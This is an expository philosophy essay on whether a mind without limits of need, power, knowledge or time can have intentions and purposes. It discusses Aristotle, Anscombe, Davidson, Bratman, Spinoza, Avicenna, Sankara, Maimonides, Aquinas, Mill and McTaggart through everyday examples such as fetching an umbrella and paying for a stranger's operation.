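# Can an unlimited mind have intentions and purposes? Agency in divine, ideal and more capable minds

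## What do intention, purpose and an unlimited mind mean?

Several traditions describe minds that lack some limit human minds have. The God of Jewish, Christian and Muslim theology knows everything and can do anything. Idealist philosophers, who hold that reality is fundamentally mental, have written of an absolute mind with nothing outside it. Decision theorists reason about an ideal agent that can calculate without using any time or effort. Most people who describe these minds also say that the minds have wills and intentions and act for purposes, using the same words that humans use about one another.

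It is not obvious that the words "intention" and "purpose" apply to an unlimited mind. People act because they want something they do not have, and they think first because they must work out how to get it. A mind that lacked nothing and had nothing to work out would have neither of these reasons, so it is unclear what it would do.

The puzzle is at least as old as Aristotle, who tried to explain in *On the Heavens* why the outermost heaven has a single motion and the bodies below it have many. He suggested thinking of the stars as living agents. In his account, the best-placed thing has its good without acting, the next best gets it by one simple action, and things further down need long chains of actions or never get it. Action requires both an end and a means, but the perfect thing "has no need of action, since it is itself the end".

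### Fetching an umbrella

Nora has to walk to work on Monday, and on Sunday evening she hears that it will probably rain. She wants to arrive dry. Arriving dry is her end, or purpose, meaning the outcome she aims at in whatever she does about the rain. Her wanting it is a pro-attitude, the philosophers' term for any state of favouring an outcome. Wanting is the most familiar kind, but thinking something a duty or judging it good also counts. Nora still favours being dry when she is sitting dry at her desk, so a pro-attitude does not by itself show that anything is missing. A mind that lacked nothing could therefore have many pro-attitudes, though there might be nothing for it to do about them.

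An end also doesn't have to lie beyond the action. If Nora goes out because she likes walking in the rain, the walk itself is her end. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that making always aims at a product, whereas "good action itself is its end". This fits poorly with the two terms of *On the Heavens*, and it allows the argument that a perfect being acts.

When Nora compares the umbrella, a raincoat and the bus on Sunday evening, she is deliberating, which means weighing options to decide what to do. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means, not ends (a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal), and only about things that our own efforts can bring about and that could still go either way. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or the past, or about how to write the letters of the alphabet, since nobody is in doubt about how to write them. The restriction to means looks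 too strict, because Nora might well weigh arriving dry against the pleasure of a wet walk. The other limits are harder to reject, and they suggest that a mind that was never in doubt might have no practical questions to deliberate about.

Then Nora decides on the umbrella, meaning that she settles on one option among several that she takes to be open. If the coat had been at the cleaner's and the buses on strike, leaving only the umbrella, she would have found out what she was going to do, which is not quite the same as deciding it. Aristotle's nearest term is choice, which he defined as "deliberate desire of things in our own power" and distinguished from wish. A person can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but can choose only what she thinks her own efforts could achieve. An all-powerful mind could choose almost anything it wished for. The exception would be changing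 the past, since Aristotle also quotes the poet Agathon, who held that even God cannot undo what has been done.

After the decision, Nora has an intention, a word that covers two things. On Sunday night she has a future-directed intention, a commitment to do something later. On Monday morning, with her hand in the cupboard, she has an intention in action, the aim with which she is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms, because it separates her further aim (to get the umbrella) from the fact that she is opening the cupboard intentionally. Someone can wave an arm intentionally without having planned to, or intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so a mind might have one kind of intention and not the other. A timeless mind has no "later" in its own life for a future-directed intention to be about, but that alone does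 not settle whether it could have an aim in what it does.

### Three accounts of intention

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an intention at all, and the disagreement affects which minds can have one.

According to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. That sense, as O'Brien quotes her in *Actions and questions*, is the one in which "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". If we ask Nora why she is opening the cupboard, she might say "To get the umbrella", and if we ask why she wants the umbrella, "To stay dry". Each later answer gives the intention with which she does the earlier things, and the series ends when she says what is desirable about the thing she wants. If someone asks why she knocked over a cup, "I was startled" is not an answer of this kind, because it gives a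 cause rather than a reason. The question also doesn't apply to something she doesn't know she is doing. If the cupboard door is waking the baby and she has no idea, she is not waking the baby intentionally.

On this account, complete knowledge does not threaten intentional action in this respect, because an all-knowing agent could never escape the question by pleading ignorance of what it was doing. But it would foresee an enormous number of side effects, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent brings about such effects intentionally. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knowing the water is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that this reply falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that he poisons the household intentionally, although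 he does not intend their deaths. The distinction between what an agent intends and what it merely lets follow would matter a great deal for a mind that foresees everything.

Anscombe's account is difficult to apply to a mind with unlimited power. She thought the mark of practical reasoning was that the thing wanted lies at a distance from the action. "For no particular reason" is sometimes an acceptable answer to "Why did you do that?", but if it were the only answer anyone gave, there would be no intentional action, so some chains of reasons must exist. A mind that got whatever it wanted the moment it wanted it might have no such chains.

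In 1963, Donald Davidson explained action in terms of the agent's states of mind. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides the account into two claims. The first is that someone's reason for doing something consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The second is that the reason causes the action. For example, Nora favours keeping dry and believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry, and together these make her take it. The second claim answers a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates with a man called Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes the barber sells it, so either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson thought that only causation could explain why the desire for a haircut, and not the desire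 for a soda, was Larry's reason for going.

The belief and want must cause the action in the right way, and it has proved hard to specify what that way is. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and want have caused exactly the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. The 1963 account also doesn't cover Nora on Sunday night, when she has not yet done anything. Davidson came to accept this, and later identified intending with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable.

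Nothing in Davidson's account requires a lack, which makes it friendlier than one might expect to a self-sufficient mind. It does seem to require at least two states and a causal relation between those states and an action, which is an odd thing to look for in a mind without parts. (Time is less of a problem than it first appears. Some causal theorists hold that an intention sustains an action while it goes on, and need not come before it.)

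Michael Bratman argues that an intention is a commitment within a plan, which even the strongest desire is not. A person can want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, yet not go until they intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes". People tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, and use them as a starting point for further reasoning. Someone who has decided to walk instead of taking the bus, for example, stops thinking about the bus and starts thinking about where they left their umbrella. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) adds that such partial plans suit agents with limited resources. An agent without those limits might therefore have no use for them.

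So the same mind could have intentions by Davidson's standard but not by Bratman's. A claim that God does or does not intend things isn't very useful until the speaker says which standard they are using.

### Ways of being unlimited

"Unlimited" is no clearer than "intention", and "infinite" is even less clear. Oppy, in *God and Infinity*, traces "infinite" to the Greek *apeiron*, the opposite of a limit or border. The early philosopher Anaximander used the Greek word for the imperishable source of everything, while the Pythagoreans used it for the disorderly and bad. Modern mathematics has kept only the idea of having no bound. Oppy thinks that calling God infinite most plausibly means that God is "infinite in certain respects", which then need to be specified. They can hardly include every respect, since nobody means that God is both infinitely knowledgeable and infinitely ignorant, and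 few would say that God has infinitely many parts.

According to the traditional doctrine of divine simplicity, God has no parts and no properties distinct from God. The word "infinite" can be used to mean either "no parts" or "no limit on parts", although these are close to opposites.

Even in a single respect, having no limit may not mean having an infinite amount. Oppy's example is presence in space. A being present everywhere in a finite universe is present to only a finite volume, but it is still omnipresent because there is nowhere else to be. His rough definitions of omnipotence and omniscience also appeal to what is possible. An omnipotent God can do whatever it is logically possible for God to do, and an omniscient God knows the truth or falsity of every proposition for which such knowledge is logically possible.

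Timelessness requires more than living for ever. Stump and Kretzmann defended the traditional definition in *Eternity* (1981), and in a later article they give it as "the complete possession all at once of illimitable life". The limit on computation comes from a different literature. Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) describes an idealised agent that could calculate, at each instant, which available course of action had the highest expected value by its own lights. Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* uses Bratman's name for such agents, "frictionless deliberators".

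These limits can be lifted one at a time. A Nora with boundless computation could compare every coat, route and bus timetable instantly, but if she had only the forecast, she still wouldn't know whether it was going to rain. Bratman and colleagues draw this distinction between agents short of computing resources and agents short of knowledge. A Nora who knew everything but could do nothing would know exactly how wet she was going to get and be unable to prevent it. The claim that some of the limits go together needs an argument, and theologians have offered some. Stump and Kretzmann, for example, hold that absolute perfection entails timelessness.

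Each absent limit has its own charge against agency.

| Limit that is absent | What the mind is like | What critics say it then loses |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Self-sufficient: no needs, and no good left to gain | Acting for an end |
| Power | Able to bring about any possible outcome directly | Means, effort and plans |
| Knowledge | Omniprescient: knows in advance everything that will happen, its own acts included | Deliberation, decision and the forming of intentions |
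| Time | Timeless: no before or after in its own life | Future-directed intention, and any response that involves change |
| Parts | Simple: no parts, and no properties distinct from itself | Any difference between the mind and its various intentions |
| Computation | Able to work out the best available act at once | Deliberation that takes time, and commitments that save it |

The row on knowledge has the most developed argument behind it. Hunt, in *Omniprescient Agency*, starts from a principle that many philosophers have found close to certain, that one cannot deliberate over what one already knows will happen. This poses little difficulty for humans, who know little of the future and would not deliberate about the parts they do know, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Kapitan (1997), in *Acting and the Open Future*, extended the argument from deliberation to intention. He argued that no agent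 can be omniscient, because an agent has to acquire intentions, acquiring one involves a sense that the future is open, and complete foreknowledge rules out that sense. On time, Stump and Kretzmann quote Nicholas Wolterstorff, who rejected divine eternity as incompatible with biblical theology because a God who redeems people changes, and so cannot be eternal.

The rows sometimes overlap. In *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, Kapitan holds that an agent can intend to do something only if it first feels that doing so will take effort, that the effort might succeed, and that the outcome is not yet fixed. Foreknowledge threatens the last condition, and unlimited power threatens the first.

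The right-hand column also describes several distinct losses, so an argument that a mind does not deliberate does not show that it lacks purposes. Suppose Nora sees at a glance that the umbrella is best. She picks it up without deliberating, but she still does so in order to stay dry. This leaves some room for a position like Alston's. In *Divine and Human Action*, he suggests that if God is a personal agent in the same basic sense as ourselves, many human concepts will apply to God "perhaps with a little doctoring". How far a concept can be altered before it becomes a different concept will vary from row to row.

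### Unlimited and merely more capable

Here, a more capable mind means a finite mind that outperforms humans at most tasks. It may know far more than Nora and calculate far faster, but it does not know everything, cannot bring about every outcome and needs time for some calculations. No row in the table describes it.

Conclusions about an unlimited mind do not necessarily apply in part to a more capable mind that still has limits. Even if a mind with no limits has no purposes, a mind with fewer limits need not have fewer purposes. A feature can remain fully present however far the limits are reduced, and disappear only when they are gone entirely. If Nora's walk to the cupboard is cut by half, and by half again, she still has to walk until the distance is zero.

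For Aristotle, plants have perhaps one kind of action, the lower animals have more, and human beings have the greatest variety on earth because they can secure many goods. This trend does not extend to a perfect being, which does not act at all because it already has the good. The earth does not move either in his astronomy, but for the opposite reason, since it is too far from the good to try for it.

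Some features seem to fade gradually. Aristotle observed that people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exactly worked out, so a mind with a more exact grasp of a subject would probably deliberate less about it. The total amount of deliberation might not fall, though, because a mind that no longer has to think about gymnastics can take up something harder.

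In John Conway's theory of numbers, there is a place beyond the end of the entire number line. It is greater than every number on the line, including Georg Cantor's infinite numbers, and cannot be reached by moving any distance along it. Oppy suggests that an attribute with no limit of size belongs there.

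## Does acting for an end show that the agent lacks something?

A hungry person cooks so that she can eat, and once she has eaten she stops cooking. Some philosophers have thought that all purposes are like this, and that a mind with no needs would therefore have no reason to do anything. Their argument is short:

1. Whoever acts for an end seeks a good that they do not yet have.
2. A perfect being already has every good.
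3. So a perfect being does not act for ends.

"Perfect" here means only self-sufficient, so the argument doesn't depend on how much the being knows or whether it is in time. The second premise is close to a definition, so most of the disagreement is about the first.

As it stands, the first premise is false. Nora is already dry under her umbrella, and she holds it up to stay dry. The premise is easy to repair, since people only protect goods that they might lose, and a perfect being could not lose any. A more serious problem is that a good can be missing without being missing from the agent. Suppose Ines has her health, good friends, a house she likes and more money than she could ever spend. She hears about a stranger who can't afford a £20,000 operation, and she pays for it anonymously. Before she paid, something she favoured had not happened, but it doesn't obviously follow that she lacked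 anything.

### Spinoza's case against divine purposes

The best-known version of the argument from need is in the *Ethics* (1677) of the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that God is the only substance and that everything else exists in God. It appears in an appendix against the belief that God made everything for human beings, and made human beings to worship him. Spinoza thought people came to this belief because they themselves act for the sake of what is useful to them. They find teeth useful for chewing and the sun useful for light, and since they know they did not make these things, they infer that someone else made them for human use. Having no information about this maker, they imagine one with motives like their own.

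Spinoza objects that "if God acts for an object, he necessarily desires something which he lacks". Lin (2006), in *Teleology and Human Action in Spinoza*, fills in the steps. One acts for a goal only if one wants it, and one wants only what one lacks. Anything that lacks something would be improved by getting it, but a perfect thing cannot be improved. So a perfect thing lacks nothing, wants nothing and acts for no end.

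The argument is weak in how it uses the word "lacks". Ines lacks a broken leg, and she would not be better off with one, so "lacks" must mean something like "lacks what would be good for it to have". But on that meaning it is no longer obvious that people want only what they lack, because Ines wants the stranger to have an operation that would do Ines no good.

Spinoza knew that theologians had a reply of this sort. They distinguished an end of want, where an agent is trying to get something it needs, from an end of assimilation, where it is trying to make other things like itself, as a teacher tries to make her pupils know what she knows. Spinoza replied that the same theologians admit that God made everything for God's own sake and not for the sake of creation. Before creation there was nothing except God for whose sake God could act. So, he argued, God must have lacked and desired whatever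 God created the means of getting.

This is too quick. "For God's own sake" could mean that God was going to benefit, and then Spinoza is right. It could also mean that God's goodness was the reason for making things. A woman who loves geometry might teach it for the sake of geometry, although her teaching does nothing for geometry and she already knows the theorems. Spinoza gives no argument against the second reading. He does point to a real difficulty, though, which is that before creation there is nobody else to benefit. (His talk of "before" must be a concession to his opponents, since he says elsewhere in the *Ethics* that there is no before or after in eternity.)

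Another of Spinoza's objections to divine purposes is that an end ought to be better than the means to it. He held that whatever God produces directly is more perfect than whatever comes about through a long series of causes. If God made the first things in order to get the last, the last would have to be the best. Lin gives the example of God making the laws of nature so that humans would worship him. In Spinoza's system, those laws follow directly from God and nothing outside them limits them, while many things limit human beings, so it would be odd for the laws to exist for the sake of the worshippers.

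Another objection is that purposes reverse cause and effect. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, anyone who says that it fell in order to kill him is treating the death as a cause of the fall. Robert Pasnau points out that the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas had already considered this objection. The usual answer, which Lin also gives, is that the action is caused by a desire for the outcome, and this desire comes before the action. For example, a man who makes a cutting remark to humiliate his rival wants the humiliation before he speaks. The objection therefore applies to stones but not to agents who think of the outcome beforehand.

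Spinoza also thought that if God acted for an end, God would be aiming at a standard outside himself, which Spinoza called "subjecting God to the dominion of destiny". He thought even the theory that everything depends on the will of an indifferent God was closer to the truth. A theologian can avoid this objection by replying that God aims at his own goodness. But God already has that goodness, so the reply leads back to the argument from need.

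### Spinoza's alternative

Spinoza replaced purposes with necessity. He argued that everything an infinite intellect could conceive follows from God's nature, just as it follows from a triangle's nature that its angles add up to two right angles. God is free in Spinoza's sense because he acts from his own nature alone, and there is nobody else to constrain him. But God does not act from free will. A will is a particular way of thinking, which needs a cause like everything else in the world, and it belongs to God's nature no more than motion and rest do. Even if God's essence included a will, Spinoza thought, it would have no more in common with a human will than the constellation called the Dog has with a barking dog.

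He concludes from this that the world could not have been different. A different world would have needed a different divine nature, and that nature would also have had to exist, so there would have been two Gods.

It is not clear why any of this should exclude purposes. Lin sees no obvious connection between lacking freedom and lacking an end, and he suggests that Spinoza had in mind a picture in which God surveys ideas of all the worlds he might make and then selects one by an act of will. Spinoza counts both intellect and will among God's effects, so they could not have existed first for God to use in surveying and selecting. Lin considers an objection, which he owes to Michael Della Rocca, that God might first produce his ideas and volitions without any purpose and then use them to produce everything else. Lin answers that for Spinoza the idea of a thing and the thing itself are the same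 thing looked at in two ways, and nothing can be the model for itself.

Carvalho (2020), in *The Issue Of Teleology In Spinoza*, reads Spinoza as assuming that an agent acts for an end only if it can choose and has several possible outcomes to choose among. Spinoza's God meets neither condition, since everything possible is also actual.

But these conditions seem too strict. Even when the umbrella is Nora's only option, she takes it in order to stay dry. Having no alternatives may deprive her of a decision without depriving her of a purpose. Carvalho considers a similar objection, which he associates with Leibniz, that God could act both by necessity and for ends. Against that position, necessity alone is not enough, and Spinoza also has to rely on his claim that no idea of the world comes before the world and guides the making of it. Someone who rejects that part of his metaphysics can accept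 the triangle and keep the purposes. (Whether a being that is bound to do what is best acts freely is a separate matter.)

Spinoza's readers disagree about whether he thought human beings have purposes. Lin thinks he did, since the argument from need does not apply to people, who want things they lack. Hübner, in *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, thinks he rejected ends altogether, and quotes a later passage on what people mean when they say that a house exists for living in. According to Spinoza, this means only that somebody imagined the comforts of home life and had an appetite to build. The appetite is an ordinary cause that comes before the house. If Hübner is right, need is irrelevant, because beings with needs don't strictly have ends either.

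The disagreement is partly about words. Suppose a mental state that represents an end produces an effect. Hübner does not call this teleology, or explanation by purposes, but Davidson, who has a causal account of action, counts it as acting for a reason. By Davidson's standard, Spinoza's builder has a purpose and Spinoza's God does not.

### Plotinus and Avicenna

Long before Spinoza, Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century, held that the world came from a perfect source without anyone intending it. He traced everything to a first principle that he called the One, which needs nothing. Things come from it much as heat comes from fire and cold from snow. He also denied that a divine mind planned the visible world. It did not think of the earth, decide to put it in the middle, and then go on to think about water. People reason things out because they do not yet have the answer, and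 Plotinus saw no reason to think this was true of a divine mind, which already has it.

His work influenced the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ibn Sina's Metaphysics*, Avicenna wrote a commentary on the so-called *Theology of Aristotle*, which is really a reworking of part of Plotinus.

Avicenna gave the argument from need a sharper form. He reasoned that if an agent has a purpose, achieving it must be better for that agent than not achieving it. The purpose therefore completes the agent, so an agent that was already complete could not have one. This applies to kind purposes as well as selfish ones. Someone who gives to win thanks or a good name is trading, and someone who gives because it is better for them to be a giver also gets something. This version is much harder to answer than Spinoza's because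 it already covers the case of Ines.

According to Julie Swanstrom, Avicenna distinguished acting by natural necessity, as fire produces heat, from acting voluntarily and from acting with an intention, so he could say that the world comes from God voluntarily but not by intention. On this view, God knows what comes from him and is content with it, but does not produce it in order to bring anything about for himself. Swanstrom argues that God is nevertheless not free to refrain, since his will cannot change and he has already created. A person who hums while she works can likewise know that she is humming and be happy to do so without having any aim in it. Her humming is hardly accidental, though in English it sounds odd to call it voluntary but unintended.

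### Creation as play

Indian philosophers arrived at the same argument. The *Brahma Sutra* is a collection of very short aphorisms that the Vedanta school treats as canonical. One of them (2.1.32) objects to the view that Brahman, the highest reality, created the world, on the ground that people act from motives. Sankara's *Brahma Sutra Bhashya*, a commentary probably from the eighth century, expands this objection into a dilemma with an extra branch. The objection starts from the premise that an intelligent person does not take on even a small task, let alone making a world, unless it serves some purpose of his own. If Brahman had a purpose in making the world, Brahman was not self-sufficient, and if Brahman had no motive, there would have been no activity. The extra branch is that Brahman acted without a motive, as people sometimes do in a frenzy, but that would contradict Brahman's omniscience.

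Ramanuja's commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras*, written some centuries later, fills a gap in this objection. A motive can be to benefit oneself or to benefit others, so a being with all its wishes fulfilled might still act for others. The expanded objection is that pity would have moved such a being to make an entirely happy world, but this one contains birth, old age, death and hell.

The answer, in the next aphorism (2.1.33), is that creation is *lila*, or play. Sankara compares it to the recreations of princes who have no unfulfilled desires, and to breathing, which goes on by its own nature and for no further purpose. Vireshwarananda (1936), in *Brahma Sutras (Shankara Bhashya)*, adds the example of children who play just for fun. Sankara admits that a close observer might find some subtle motive behind human play, but says the Lord can have none, since scripture says that all the Lord's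 wishes are fulfilled. He adds that creation seems a huge undertaking to us but is easy for a being of unlimited power.

The examples of princes and breathing differ. People don't usually breathe for a reason, so if creation is like breathing, it isn't an action with an end, and Sankara's view is close to Plotinus's comparison with fire. Some of his commentators read him this way, explaining that the Lord could not have stayed at rest because his connection with *maya*, the power behind appearances, makes creation unavoidable. Sankara adds that the doctrine of creation concerns only the apparent world and not the highest reality, so for him little depends on the answer.

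If creation is like a prince's game, it does have an end, although the end is the game itself. Ramanuja takes this view. His example is a great king who plays a ball game only to amuse himself, and he says plainly that play is Brahman's motive. Aquinas would have agreed that an activity can be its own end. He considered the objection that people play, contemplate and stroke their beards without any end, and replied that contemplation is its own end and that play sometimes is too, although people also play so that they can work better afterwards. He attributed beard-stroking to the imagination rather than the intellect. Ramanuja's example of the king's game seems comparable to contemplation, and Sankara's example of breathing to beard-stroking.

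If the king plays because he is bored, he lacks amusement and plays to get it, so the argument from need applies to him. The reply works only if he plays out of high spirits and his enjoyment is part of playing, not a remedy for a lack of enjoyment. People do seem to play like this, especially children, but it is harder to know whether any of them is free of needs while playing.

### Maimonides and the purpose of the universe

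Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, would not have accepted play as an answer. In the *Guide for the Perplexed*, he divides human actions into four classes. An action is in vain if it fails to achieve its aim, such as treating a patient who does not recover. It is purposeless if it has no aim, like fiddling with one's hands while thinking about something else. It is trivial if it aims at something of little use, like dancing, unless the dancer does it to aid digestion. It is good if it achieves a necessary or useful aim. Maimonides dismissed the suggestion that monkeys exist for our amusement as nonsense, and he held that no action of God's could be in vain, purposeless or trivial.

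Maimonides thought it absurd to ask what the universe is for, and he showed why by pursuing the question. Suppose that everything exists for human beings, and that human beings exist to serve God. We can then ask what that service is for. It does not make God more perfect, and God would lose nothing if nothing else existed. If the service is for our own perfection, we can ask what our perfection is for. He wrote that the questions have to stop at the answer "It was the Will of God, or His Wisdom decreed it".

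Spinoza called this kind of answer "the sanctuary of ignorance". He described people who ask why the wind blew as the stone fell and why the man was walking past, and who keep asking until their opponent takes refuge in the will of God.

The charge is not entirely fair to Maimonides, who himself criticized theologians for explaining everything by God's will. He said they make God's actions worse than purposeless, because their God knowingly does things for no reason, while a person who fiddles with his hands does not notice what he is doing. Maimonides held that each thing exists for its own sake, and that God intended to give existence to everything that could have it, because "existence is undoubtedly good". By Anscombe's standard, he can sensibly stop explaining there, since he has said what is desirable about the thing wanted.

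He also warned against inferring a thing's purpose from its benefits to us. The stars give us light, but that does not show that God made them for us. A citizen whose house is safe from thieves at night would make the same mistake if he thought his country chose its king to guard it.

### Aquinas on acting without acquiring

Aquinas had to address the argument from need because he believed both that God needs nothing and that every agent acts for an end. In the *Summa Theologiae*, in a question titled *The Procession of Creatures from God*, he asked whether God is the final cause of all things, meaning the end for which they exist. The first objection he listed is that acting for an end seems to belong to something that needs the end, and since God needs nothing, God does not act for an end.

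His answer begins with the claim that every agent acts for an end, since otherwise it would be chance that one result followed rather than another. He then considers one thing acting on another. The agent tends to give the same thing that the other tends to receive. When fire heats iron, for instance, the heat the fire gives is the heat the iron gets (he uses fire and iron in the same question, but for a different purpose). So the two share one end, which the agent has by giving and the other thing has by receiving.

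Most agents both change other things and are changed by them, so in acting they also try to acquire something. Aquinas calls these imperfect agents. Nothing acts on God, so God is not trying to acquire anything and "intends only to communicate His own perfection", which is his goodness. Creatures try to acquire their own perfection, which is a likeness of God's. In this sense God's goodness is the end of everything, including things that have no knowledge of God. Aquinas concludes that only an imperfect agent acts from need, and adds that God alone is perfectly generous because God does not act for his own advantage.

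This also deals with Spinoza's point about means and ends. Aquinas accepted that an end is nobler than whatever serves it. He concluded that the creature cannot be the ultimate end of God's action, and is an end only insofar as it resembles God. The last things in the series of causes therefore do not have to be the best.

The opening claim is less secure. If an agent has an end whenever it produces one definite result rather than another, then fire has an end, and so does the God of Spinoza's *Ethics*, from whom everything follows in one definite way. Aquinas contrasts acting for an end with chance, but the angles of Spinoza's triangle equal two right angles neither by chance nor for the sake of anything. To get from a definite result to a purpose in the ordinary sense, Aquinas also needs the premise that God knows and wills the result, which he believed but this argument does not establish.

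The argument does include a description of how something could act for an end without needing anything. A thing that already has some good can act so that others have it too. The question is whether the giver gains anything by doing this.

### A gift from someone who needs nothing

Avicenna would ask whether paying for the operation was better for Ines than keeping her money. If it was, she lacked something until she paid, even if only the satisfaction of having helped. If it was not, it is hard to see why she paid.

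Most actual donors probably do get something from giving, such as pleasure or relief from guilt, and a donor who says "because I care" may mean partly that she would have been unhappy not to give. But this doesn't show that she gave in order to feel better. Suppose someone offers Ines a pill that would give her a vivid false memory of having paid, with the same contentment, and leave her £20,000 better off. If she wanted contentment, she should take the pill. If she turns it down, she wanted the stranger to have the operation. Her contentment afterwards would come from having got what she wanted, so it can't be what she wanted in the first place.

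This suggests that the second half of the dilemma is mistaken. Paying might be no better *for Ines*, but she could still judge it better because it is better for the stranger. Judging something good is a pro-attitude, so on Davidson's account it can give her a reason to act. The dilemma assumes that only an agent's own good can give it such a reason, and Avicenna's opponents need not grant that.

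His defenders could offer another argument. Ines has a reason to pay only if she cares whether the stranger recovers. If she cares, she has a wish that is unfulfilled until the operation takes place, and an unfulfilled wish seems to be a lack.

That depends on what a person's good consists in. On one theory of well-being, what is good for people is getting what they want. If that is right, every unfulfilled wish is a lack, including a wish for someone else's health, and the argument from need succeeds. Ramanuja's description of Brahman as having all its wishes eternally fulfilled fits this theory well. But the theory also implies that if the stranger moves abroad and recovers there without Ines ever hearing of it, her life has gone better. Some philosophers accept this, but it is strange. If a person's good consists instead in things like health, knowledge and friendship, Ines can have all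 of them while the stranger is still ill.

A subtler version of the objection is that generosity is itself a good. A person who gives seems better than one who could give and doesn't, so perhaps Ines improved herself by paying, and perhaps a God who had created nothing would have been less good. Aquinas's side can answer that the gift came from a generosity she already had, just as a doctor on a desert island still has her skill when she has no patients.

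This answer raises a problem, however. If God would have been exactly as good without a world, his goodness doesn't explain why there is one. The alternative is that perfect goodness necessarily gives, as fire necessarily heats, in which case God never lacked anything. That brings Aquinas's position much closer to Plotinus's, and somewhat closer to Spinoza's.

The comparison with Ines also fails in one respect. Her stranger exists and is ill before she does anything, but before a creation there is nobody to help. A creator who acts for the sake of creatures therefore has to think, as Maimonides did, that it is good for things to exist at all. The objector in Ramanuja's commentary, with old age, death and hell in mind, would ask whom it was good for. This objection is a serious reason to doubt that a kind and perfect being made this particular world, but it does not support the first premise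 of the argument from need, because someone who chooses a terrible present for a friend may still have chosen it entirely for the friend's sake.

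## Would an all-powerful mind have any use for means and plans?

Suppose Aquinas was right that a being who needs nothing can still give things to others. If that being is also all-powerful, it is not clear why it would take any intermediate steps to do so. To help the stranger, Ines had to send money to a hospital, where a surgeon had to use a scalpel. An all-powerful Ines could have made the stranger well just by willing it, so arranging and paying for the surgery would have been pointless.

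John Stuart Mill turned this thought into an argument in *Theism*, an essay published in 1874, the year after he died. Because the eye looks like a device for seeing, Mill thought it fairly probable that some intelligence had designed it. But people use devices when they can't get what they want directly. Mill pointed out that nobody uses machinery to move their own arms unless they are paralysed. If the creator's word were enough to produce sight, there would be no need for a lens and a retina. So Mill held that each sign of design in nature is "so much evidence against the Omnipotence of the Designer".

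He thought a careful choice of means would be even stranger. If the means have only the power that the creator gives them, and the creator could have given the same power to anything else, picking the right ones takes no skill.

Mill concluded that the maker of the world had probably worked with materials that he did not make and could not alter, but not that the maker had no purposes. When Mill asked who would resort to means "if to attain his end his mere word was sufficient", he assumed that someone who used no means could still have an end.

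Some theologians suggested God used contrivances so that people would recognise his work. Mill answered that God could have made people recognise it by willing that they should. Others said God must have wise reasons unknown to us. Mill thought this also implied a limit on God's power. A good reason for leaving out something obviously good would be that it got in the way of something better, but an omnipotent being could have made the two compatible.

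The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart gave a tighter version in *Some Dogmas of Religion* (1930, first published 1906). He defined means as things that have no worth in themselves but are right to use because we cannot reach some worthwhile end without them. An omnipotent God could reach any end without means, so a wise and omnipotent God would not use them. McTaggart also did not think we could treat everything in the world as an end in itself, since the universe would hardly be less good if some man had one hair fewer.

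Means that are bad in themselves make the problem worse. A surgeon may be right to cut off a child's leg if nothing else will save the child. McTaggart compared an omnipotent God who used such means to a father who breaks his son's leg for no reason and then chooses to have it amputated when it could be completely cured.

When the means are harmless, McTaggart's claim about wisdom seems too strong. Nora would be foolish to walk to work by way of the next town, because it would take all morning. A being with unlimited power loses nothing by a detour, so it has no reason to avoid one, though it has no reason to take one either. This doesn't undermine Mill's claim about evidence, since we would still expect eyes more from a designer who needed them to give creatures sight than from one who didn't.

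### Ends that depend on something else

Even an all-powerful being could not reach some ends directly, at least if omnipotence covers only what is logically possible, as in Oppy's definition. It could not make a tune without making the earlier notes before the later ones, or bring about forgiveness where there is nothing to forgive.

The early notes of a tune are part of what the composer wants, so McTaggart would not have to count them as means. Forgiveness is a harder case for him. It requires a wrong to forgive, but the wrong is not part of the forgiveness and no one has to want it for its own sake, so the wrong fits his own definition of a means.

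McTaggart would answer that a being bound by logic is not omnipotent. If God cannot create a man who is not a man, he argued, then there is something God cannot do. Mill likewise had in mind a being "not restricted by conditions of possibility". The disagreement is partly about the word "omnipotent", but the strict meaning has an odd consequence for choice. McTaggart observes that he can draw a triangle or not draw one, and that these are definite possibilities for him only because something other than his will prevents him from doing both. An omnipotent God would face no definite possibilities. It is then hard to see what a decision would be, since choosing one thing would not rule anything out.

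The weaker meaning seems better. On it, an all-powerful being still has to choose between a world that contains forgiveness and a world that contains no wrongs, so Mill was mistaken to say that an all-powerful being never has to weigh one consideration against another. But this doesn't help much with his original example, because seeing does not logically require a retina, and the theologians he was arguing with believed that God sees everything without one.

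### Acting through other things

A father who has the power to tie his son's shoelaces in five seconds may wait five minutes while the boy ties them, because he wants the boy to be the one who does it. He can't achieve that by tying them himself.

Aquinas thought that God acts through creatures for a similar reason. He held that God governs lower things through higher ones out of generosity, not weakness, so that creatures too have the dignity of being causes. This is more convincing for people than for parts of the eye. It is good for a person to do things for himself, but it is less obvious what is good about a lens doing something that God could have done without it. Aquinas would answer that the order among created things is better than any one of them alone. Anyone who doesn't share this view will still find most of anatomy surprising as the work of an all-powerful being.

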